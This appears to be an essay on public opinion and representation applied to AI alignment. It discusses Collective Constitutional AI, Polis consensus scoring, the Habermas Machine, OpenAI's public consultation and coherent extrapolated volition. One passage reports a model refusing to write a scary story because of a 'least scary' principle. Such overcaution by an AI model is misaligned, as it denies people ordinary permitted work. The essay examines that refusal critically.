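Bourdieu and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes to see which questions about education pollsters had thought worth asking. They found more than 200 from the years after May 1968, and fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but hardly ever whether the curriculum should change. He concluded that most of the questions reflected the worries of people in power.

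Opinions also differ in weight. Bourdieu says a minister of education pays less attention to a poll than to a telephone call from a dean or a visit from the head of an elite college. He calls opinions backed by organised people "mobilised opinion".

Many people give no opinion when polled. Bourdieu found that women left questions unanswered more often than men, and that the gap grew as the questions became more political. In one of his examples, 20 per cent of people support the government, 50 per cent oppose it and 30 per cent do not reply. A newspaper that leaves out the 30 per cent can report that 71 per cent oppose the government.

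People who do answer may be answering a different question from the one the pollster meant to ask. Bourdieu says that workers tend to treat the punishment of children as a moral matter, while richer people may see it as a political one. A pollster who reads every answer as political will conclude that workers are authoritarian, although they are more willing than the rich to change the social order.

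Bourdieu remarks that politicians who used to say God was on their side now say that public opinion is. The title of his paper, "Public Opinion Does Not Exist", is stronger than his argument. He concludes only that public opinion does not exist in the form pollsters suppose, as a sum of separate answers. In his account, organised groups have explicit positions, and other people have inclinations that they have not yet put into words.

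Survey researchers have accepted some of this and tried to measure it. Les cafés de la statistique's *La mesure de l'opinion publique* (2011) summarises a discussion with the French political scientists Nonna Mayer and Vincent Tiberj. Tiberj described an experiment that randomly varied the wording of a question about whether every district should reserve social housing for certain families. Agreement was 81 per cent for poor families, 58 per cent for families from "difficult suburbs" and 52 per cent for immigrant families. Support for the suburban and immigrant families fell most among people with xenophobic and authoritarian views.

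Any one of these questions alone would have given a misleading picture of what the French thought about housing. Together they showed that many people hear "immigrants" when someone says "suburbs", which they probably would not have told an interviewer directly. Mayer added that on some subjects people keep the same opinion however the interviewer words the question. The two researchers blamed a certain use of polls, especially reliance on a single question, and not polling itself. This is a good answer to Bourdieu's point about misunderstood questions, but it does not address his complaint about who chooses the subjects.

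### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a consultation in which members of the public could propose their own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

Anthropic was training its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares two answers according to a written principle, and training then favours the kind of answer it picks. The list of principles, called the "constitution", fills part of the role that OpenAI's contractors had in training InstructGPT. Anthropic had compiled its own list of 58 principles, some of them from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the list.

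Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults in the United States through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow them to match it by race. They also used two screening questions to limit the sample to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read news articles about it in the last four months. In trial runs without this filter, they had received more junk answers.

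They thought the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But passing both questions took much more than having heard of ChatGPT. A retired cleaner who had seen it mentioned on television but never discussed it would have been turned away. The quotas made the participants resemble the country in age and income, but all of them already took an interest in AI. In a 1990 lecture, part of which appears in e-flux's *Pierre Bourdieu on Manufacturing Public Debate*, Bourdieu said that lawmakers who invoke public opinion tacitly mean everyone's opinion, or the majority's, or that of the people who count. The screening questions had a practical purpose, but by using them the researchers also decided whose opinions would count as the public's.

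Participants saw one proposed rule at a time and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add rules of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That made sense for their purposes, but whoever wrote the statement may have wanted Anthropic to build a chatbot that could report illegal activity.

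The researchers wrote 21 example statements to show the first participants what a rule might look like, basing seven of them on Anthropic's constitution. They thought it unlikely that these examples affected the result much. Yet at least nine of the 21 appear in the final public constitution, some merged with similar statements from participants. The principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both Anthropic's list and the public's. Participants voted for it, and many might have thought of it themselves, but it came from the researchers' examples.

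### How Polis divides a crowd

The participants voted using a modified version of Polis, an open-source program that activists, journalists and governments have used to collect opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the program turns votes into opinion groups.

The program first makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Nobody votes on everything, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then finds the line along which the voters differ most, and a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two lines give everyone a position on a map.

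Next, the program groups people who are close together on the map. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. It never tries one, so it divides even people who agree about nearly everything into at least two groups.

In 2015 the organisers of a consultation in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should be allowed to operate there. Polis mapped the votes of 1,238 participants, and the map showed one group in favour of Uber and one against. Its first axis captured 22 per cent of the variation in the votes and its second about 6 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent. The two groups still made sense to anyone who knew about the dispute. Bourdieu would call such groups classes on paper until their members do something together, though these are based on votes instead of money and education.

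Polis uses the groups to score each statement. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member will agree:

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's consensus score.

Suppose that 100 people vote on rules for a chatbot, and a program sorts them into 60 who want the chatbot to be cautious and 40 who want it to answer freely. Seventy people agree that the chatbot should refuse risky requests, 58 from the cautious group and 12 from the other. This rule scores 59/62 × 13/42, or about 0.29. A second rule, that the chatbot should explain its refusals, also has the support of 70 people, 42 from the cautious group and 28 from the other. It scores 43/62 × 29/42, or about 0.48. If the organisers can use only one rule, they will choose the second.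 Without any groups, both rules would score 71/102, or about 0.70.

The same 100 people could divide differently. If most of the statements had been about the chatbot's manner, the program might have found 50 people who wanted it to be warm and 50 who wanted it to be businesslike. Suppose 35 people in each group want it to refuse risky requests, while 49 of the warm group and 21 of the businesslike group want explanations. The rule about risky requests now wins, although nobody has changed a vote on either rule.

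| Rule | No groups | Cautious (60) and free (40) | Warm (50) and businesslike (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse risky requests | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Explain refusals | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The grouping therefore determines which of two equally popular rules counts as the public's choice. Polis's developer, The Computational Democracy Project, acknowledges in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score "can vary significantly based on what the chosen opinion groups look like".

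Using groups can still help protect minorities. If organisers only counted votes, 60 people who agreed with each other could outvote the other 40 on every rule. Multiplying the estimates lets a small group keep a statement's score low by opposing it together. But this protects only minorities that the program identifies as groups. Suppose five of the 100 people are blind and object to a rule that would make the chatbot harder to use with a screen reader. If they are spread across both groups, their objection will hardly affect the score.

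### What the public agreed on

In the American consultation, Polis found two groups. Their published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so these figures need some caution. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, to make the two lists comparable and to avoid problems in training. The cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each.

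They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 principles for the model to follow. About half the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Such a high bar left little room for statements that people disagreed about. One statement wanted the chatbot to put the common good before individual rights, and another wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the researchers left both out. As a result, the constitution doesn't show that participants were divided on this old political question. Huang and colleagues saw the high agreement as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. The votes do show that people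 agreed on many rules, and the median statement was not very divisive. But people who agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell someone who has written a bad novel, and the researchers admit that they did not ask participants what the model should do when principles conflict.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The scores for harm differed slightly, but Huang and colleagues label them inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

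In a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion polls, the public model surprisingly resembled Americans less than Anthropic's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. If so, the participants got what they asked for, since people can have strong views on abortion and still not want a chatbot to have any. "A model that reflects the public" can therefore mean either a model that answers as people would or a quite different one that behaves as they want it to.

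### The scary story

The researchers also asked both models for a very scary story about death. Anthropic's model began one about a girl alone at home who hears a strange noise. The public model refused, apparently because its constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that is least scary".

The participants who supported this rule seem more likely to have wanted a chatbot that would not frighten them than one that refused to write ghost stories. Bourdieu advised poll readers to find out what question people thought they were answering. Huang and colleagues concede that they could have shown participants examples of how a model might behave. They also chose their test questions to bring out differences between the models, so this one refusal does not show how often such misunderstandings occurred.

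Participants could vote against a rule, propose another and leave comments in a feedback form. But Huang and colleagues describe no step in which participants read the finished constitution or tried the model and said whether it was what they had meant. The researchers could have added such a step at little expense by sending participants the constitution and twenty of the model's answers, including its refusal to tell the story.

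Most of the participants presumably disliked racist and dishonest chatbots before anyone asked them, but the researchers' procedure determined which of their wishes became principles, how those principles were worded, and which disagreements disappeared. The consultation does not seem to have turned the participants into a group. They voted separately, and nothing in the account suggests that they came to think of themselves as "the public" or could act together afterwards. Huang and colleagues say they tried not to claim too strongly that the participants represented the will of the American public. They still called the result the "Public constitution", and many people may see that name without reading the warning.

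Polis also gives participants more say over the questions than an ordinary poll does. Bourdieu wanted political parties to help people produce their own questions instead of answering other people's, and participants who write the statements come closer to that. But the organisers still choose the subject, so someone who thought Anthropic should not release the chatbot at all could not have expressed that view as a rule for its behaviour.

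Organisers, unlike participants, can discard the result. *Computing consensus* (Connor 2026) describes a civic association in a small Dutch city that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no connection between the statements Polis had identified as a consensus. He thought people could reach a consensus only by talking to each other in person. Polis analyses only the votes, not the content of the statements, so it cannot detect whether the statements form a coherent position.

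Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus", partly because it collects opinions outside the relationships in which people form them, a point she takes from Bourdieu. Her evidence is mostly press coverage and the developers' public comments, and she found no other published criticism like de la Rive Box's. "Illusion" also seems too strong for the Taiwanese case. People on both sides of the Uber dispute agreed that drivers should have liability insurance, and a government could act on that even if it was unrelated to the other popular statements. The word fits better when an organiser presents a list of popular statements as if a united public had written it.

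### A machine that writes the common statement

In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind had a model write the consensus itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes the system, which the team called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

People in Britain took part in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The model generated several statements on behalf of the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predictions as if they were votes and showed the group the winning statements. Members criticised the statement they had chosen, the model revised it, and they judged the new versions.

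The experiments involved 5,734 people. When group members compared the model's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the model's 56 per cent of the time and found them clearer and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so the result does not show that the model would beat a professional. By the end, agreement within the groups had risen by about eight percentage points on average. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

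People's opinions moved closer together during this consultation, which makes it better evidence than anything in the American exercise that consulting people can create a shared will. The change was modest, and Tessler and colleagues measured it soon afterwards. Some of it may have come from thinking about the question for longer. But a researcher who reported only the final opinions would have described a more united group than the one at the start.

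Participants in the Habermas Machine could reject a description of themselves more easily than those in Collective Constitutional AI. If a statement said that "we" wanted to lower the voting age as long as schools taught more politics, a member could object that she had never accepted the condition, and the model would take her criticism into account. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while keeping to the majority's position. But the system had already dropped some statements based on predicted votes, so members could not choose one of those even if they might have liked it. A member could also rate every version badly, but the process would still end with a statement in the group's name, even if the five members had nothing in common and "we do not agree" might have been the most accurate statement.

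### OpenAI compares the public with its rules

OpenAI consulted people about rules it had already written, its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the consultation, in which just over 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

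The company reported that people largely agreed with its rules. Where they disagreed, it used their explanations to draft changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some of these changes and put off or rejected others. For example, it declined to let its models produce more political material tailored to particular audiences, because it worried about large-scale targeted persuasion.

That may well have been the right decision, since a majority can want something dangerous and OpenAI would have to answer for the consequences. But while participants could say that an answer was bad, OpenAI decided whether that was a reason to change the rule. Participants also chose between answers that OpenAI had supplied, so their agreement with the Model Spec shows that they often preferred the same answer out of four, not that they would have written the same rules or thought these subjects the most important.

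OpenAI published the rankings and explanations, and Huang and colleagues published their participants' votes. Other researchers can use these data to divide the American participants into different groups, recalculate the scores and argue that the public wanted something else. The participants themselves would find it harder to make that argument, because Huang and colleagues identified them only by random numbers to protect their privacy. A participant who disliked the public constitution had no way to write to the other 1,001. By contrast, when M. Bayet spoke for the agrégés in 1968, his opponents knew where to find other agrégés.

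## Can "humanity" be a constituency?

Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans how a chatbot should behave. AI developers also claim to act for a much larger constituency, humanity, which nobody has ever consulted. OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which is the kind of duty a trustee owes to the people whose money she manages.

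Anthropic describes its mission more cautiously. It says in *Claude's Constitution* that it wants the world to safely make the transition through transformative AI, and that safety is crucial to "putting humanity in a strong position" to benefit from AI. It wants Claude to be helpful partly because Claude cares about the people it talks to and about "humanity as a whole".

In these passages both companies promise to serve humanity's interests, without claiming to know its will. This is easier to defend, because one can serve people's interests without consulting them, as a paramedic does when treating an unconscious man. But the man can complain when he wakes up, whereas humanity has no body that could complain to OpenAI on its behalf. Like the bridge in Hobbes's example, humanity cannot itself authorise anyone to represent it.

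In OpenAI's case, governments partly fill the gap. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so state officials can take it to court if it abandons its charitable purpose. Before it could reorganise its business in October 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who imposed conditions. People outside those two states depend on these officials to enforce a promise made to all of humanity, but have no vote in electing them.

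### A table with a row for everyone

Some researchers want AI to follow humanity's will as well as serve its interests. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose the "will of humanity" as the alignment target for the most powerful AI systems. They start from Hobbes, who described a person's will as the last appetite or aversion she has before she acts. They define a person's will as the deliberate preferences about the future that she would act on, and the will of humanity as everyone's wills combined.

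To make this usable, they imagine a table called a Will matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "Do not harm animals unnecessarily". Each cell records how well the statement fits that person's will. A computer can then score a possible future for one person by multiplying each cell in her row by how far the statement would hold in that future, and adding the results.

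People would fill in the table by voting on statements, knowing what effect their votes would have. Konya and colleagues calculate that even if everyone on Earth contributed one statement and then voted every ten seconds for a year, without sleeping, they would fill only 0.04 per cent of the cells. A model would have to predict nearly all the cells from the votes it had.

Much of what the table records would exist before anyone computed it, since people already have wishes about the future. But the voting would also change what counts as their will. A farmer who mildly dislikes the idea of robots bringing in the harvest may never write to a minister about it, so his dislike isn't yet part of his will in this sense. If an app lets him object with one tap, his dislike becomes part of his will. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and write that they see such technology as expanding human will.

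The table also doesn't show what to do when people disagree. Suppose that in one future machines take over most jobs, and in a second they take over only the jobs that people dislike. Ana and Ben score the first future at 0.9 and 0.8, while Chloe, who loves her work, scores it at −0.8. All three score the second at 0.2. The first future wins on average, by 0.3 to 0.2, and would also win a vote by two to one. The second would win under a rule that protects whoever is worst off. Konya and colleagues take no position on which rule is right, so their table does not by itself yield a single will.

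One of their proposals is to tax an AI system's revenue in proportion to its misalignment with the will of humanity, scored from 0 to 1. A system that earned $10 billion and scored 0.3 would owe $3 billion, and a different rule for combining the rows could change that bill. They want an international organisation with its own endowment to manage the table, so that no funder or government can distort it. They also want it to publish the votes, which would let outsiders check its calculations. But the organisation would still be an office in Bourdieu's sense, with the authority to announce what humanity wants.

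### What people would want if they knew more

People can be wrong about what will get them what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky, who was then planning how to build a safe superintelligence, says that Fred has decided on box A but that his "volition" is for box B.

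Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. It would first model each person, perhaps from a complete readout of her brain, and then work out what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished to be, and had developed further in the company of other people. Finally, it would look for wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

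Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as on how many people shared them. A wish would count for less if it was "muddled", meaning that it contradicted their other wishes. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent, but he gives no formula. If strength simply multiplied numbers, the minority would win by 70 to 60 if it felt seven times as strongly, but lose by 50 to 60 if it felt five times as strongly. Somebody would have to decide how to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's.

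Fred wants the diamond before anybody extrapolates his wish, and he could confirm it as soon as someone opened the boxes. His wishes about AI differ because Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and would need years of education before he could design one. Yudkowsky admits that Fred might learn different things in different circumstances and end up designing a different AI. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle. If Fred's education turned him into the scientist, it would be hard to say that he had wanted to solve the puzzle all along.

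The will of humankind would depend even more on the computation, because the AI would have to imagine conversations between people who have never met. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes of "construing" a volition and remarks that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not make it so. Someone could give that name to a procedure that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the way its leaves waved.

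Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else. But they would choose the first procedure, so he wanted it to determine which procedure humanity would prefer and, if necessary, to replace itself with that one. This would let people correct many of the programmers' mistakes, unless the first procedure got that preference wrong.

Bourdieu would want to know whether Fred could object. Yudkowsky says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks AI calls for different precautions. He first suggested that the AI should need much stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, but by the time he published the essay he considered this optional. He expected the AI to withdraw if people's extrapolated wishes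 turned against it, but that still relies on the AI's account of those wishes, so a living person who said "no" would have no guarantee that her answer counted.

Yudkowsky's plan was provisional, and he warned that he might scrap it the following year. Still, it clearly describes a representative that could claim to know the people it represents better than they know themselves. The priests in Bourdieu's account make the same claim, though Yudkowsky at least tried to write down how someone might check it.

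### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies Laclau's term to "alignment". Researchers say that AI should be aligned with "human values" or "what humans want", and few people object. But some researchers mean that AI should follow instructions, others that it should satisfy people's preferences, and others that it should not cause a catastrophe. They can agree only until a developer has to train a model, which means hiring judges, telling them what to look for and deciding whose answers count.

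Kirk and colleagues want developers to state which behaviours they ask judges to assess and who defines them, but do not recommend any option over the others. A developer can ask about something broad, such as which answer is "better", or something specific, such as honesty. It can define the term itself or leave that to the judges. When Google trained its LaMDA chatbot, it asked judges about safety and based the definition on its own principles. Anthropic asked early judges which answers were helpful or harmless, but mostly let them decide what the words meant. OpenAI asked for the "best" summary and gave detailed instructions on what made a summary good. The website LMSYS let visitors choose the better of two answers without defining "better".

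The remedy is sensible, but "alignment" is not a very good example of what Laclau meant, because it is an abstract heading, closer to "basic services" than to "water" in the shanty town. Laclau would also have warned that precision loses supporters. More people will applaud a model described as "aligned with human values" than one described as rated polite by forty contractors. Losing supporters hurts a political movement, but the precise description helps people who have to use the model, because they can disagree with the contractors.

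Three years later, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers that dealt seriously with aligning AI with values, chosen from 576 that had cited four influential papers between 2016 and 2024. Of the 94, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. Smart and colleagues also criticise companies that promise to benefit humanity without acknowledging how much human lives differ.

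These percentages are rougher than they look, because the two people who read each paper agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values and about 80 per cent of the time on whether it named a group. All four starting papers were about training models on human judgements, so the papers citing them could be expected to rely on preferences. Someone who invents a training method may not need to say whose values it will serve, but a company that uses the method has to choose, and it hides that choice if it then says that its model has "human values".

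### An adversary for humanity

A people in Laclau's sense needs an adversary, but everyone belongs to humanity, so there seems to be nobody left to oppose.

Perhaps the word "humanity" is therefore too empty to unite anyone. OpenAI can say that it works for all of humanity, and so can its competitors, regulators and religious critics, even though they disagree with one another. None of them gives anything up by saying so. Perón's name also meant incompatible things to different people, but his supporters knew whom they opposed.

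People can still cooperate for everyone's benefit without a human enemy. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments both supported the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, which had eradicated the disease by 1980. But vaccinators and officials did the work, and most of them already had jobs and the support of their governments. The campaign did not need humanity to become a people, and the virus could not be an opponent in Laclau's sense because it can't refuse a demand.

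AI might be a better adversary than a virus. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

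The statement brought together fears about jobs, civil liberties, national security and human extinction. A trade unionist worried about wages and a general worried about China may agree on little except that they don't want anyone to build this technology yet. Their agreement looks like a chain of equivalence, although superintelligence did not exist and so had not refused any demands. The signers were making a demand of the companies that wanted to build it and the governments that could stop them. They made up about one in 80,000 of the world's population, and nobody could have promised a company that the signers would accept a compromise.

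Other campaigners have named the companies as their adversary. In August 2025 more than a hundred people, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to OpenAI about its planned reorganisation. They used OpenAI's stated mission to make a claim against it, writing as members of the public whom the mission was supposed to benefit and asking whether the company would still have a legal duty to put that mission before profit.

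The following month, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi held one outside Google DeepMind's London office with the narrower demand that its chief executive say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did. In January 2026 hundreds of artists, including the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, backed a campaign by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition. They accused AI companies of stealing their work and wanted them to pay for licences and let artists refuse.

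These campaigns answer the objection that humanity has no outside. For Laclau, a people is always a part that claims to be the whole, so the frontier can run through humanity, with a few companies on one side and everyone else on the other. But the campaigners were not yet on the same side. An artist who receives a licence fee has reason to hope the AI company does well, whereas Reichstadter wanted it to stop. A company could settle with the artists one contract at a time, an example of what Laclau calls the logic of difference.

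### Schmitt's suspicion

The German jurist Carl Schmitt distrusted anyone who claimed to fight for humanity. He adapted a saying from the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon to argue that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that politics depends on distinguishing friends from enemies, and that humanity cannot wage war because it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet". In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity takes a name that belongs equally to its opponent, and may then treat the opponent as less than human.

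Schmitt joined the Nazi Party the year after this edition appeared, so his concern for people treated as less than human was selective. Chantal Mouffe, Laclau's co-author, still adopted his idea that politics always involves opponents, but she rejected his hostility to liberal democracy.

His suspicion applies to both sides of the dispute about AI. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a son with muscular dystrophy and hopes AI will find a cure. If a campaigner tells her that she is working against humanity, she can reply that she and her son belong to it too. If her employer says that humanity needs the next model quickly, a translator who lost her job to the last one can reply that she also belongs to humanity. Both the campaigner and the employer have used the word to avoid saying who gains and who loses.

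But people have also invoked humanity to include those who had been excluded. In 1787 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion for the campaign against the slave trade. It showed a kneeling man in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The campaigners demanded that the law treat enslaved people as human, without denying that the slave traders they opposed were human too. The translator could likewise insist that "all of humanity" includes her.

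### Interests that need no spokesperson

Bourdieu and Laclau explain how people come to want something together, but people also share some interests that no representative gave them. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, everyone would have a reason to want it deflected, including those who had never heard of asteroids. Konya and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree that humans should not all die next year. Kirk and colleagues think people disagree less about extremes, such as whether there is a right to life, than about how that right applies to abortion.

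This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that representation creates everything it represents. For a few questions, it also restores the test that Hayat says we lose when we give up the ordinary picture of representation. If an AI company's product killed everyone, the company would have failed humanity whatever it had said about its mission. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), Anthropic requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. The word "kill" hardly needs a spokesperson to interpret it, but "disempower" does. If one country used AI to conquer its neighbours, some people would say that humanity had lost power and others that one part of humanity had taken power from another.

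Sharing an interest doesn't make people a group, either. Eight billion people who each want to live share a wish, as the passengers on route 12 did before Anne wrote to the council, but they may have no way to act on it together. Many also feel they belong to a country or religion far more than to humanity.

A shared interest in survival doesn't settle how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a company's new AI system had a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most cancers within five years. A woman of eighty with cancer might want the company to go ahead, while her healthy granddaughter might want it to wait. Both want to live, and the grandmother may care even more about her granddaughter's survival than her own. A company that said it was acting for humanity would still have to choose between them.
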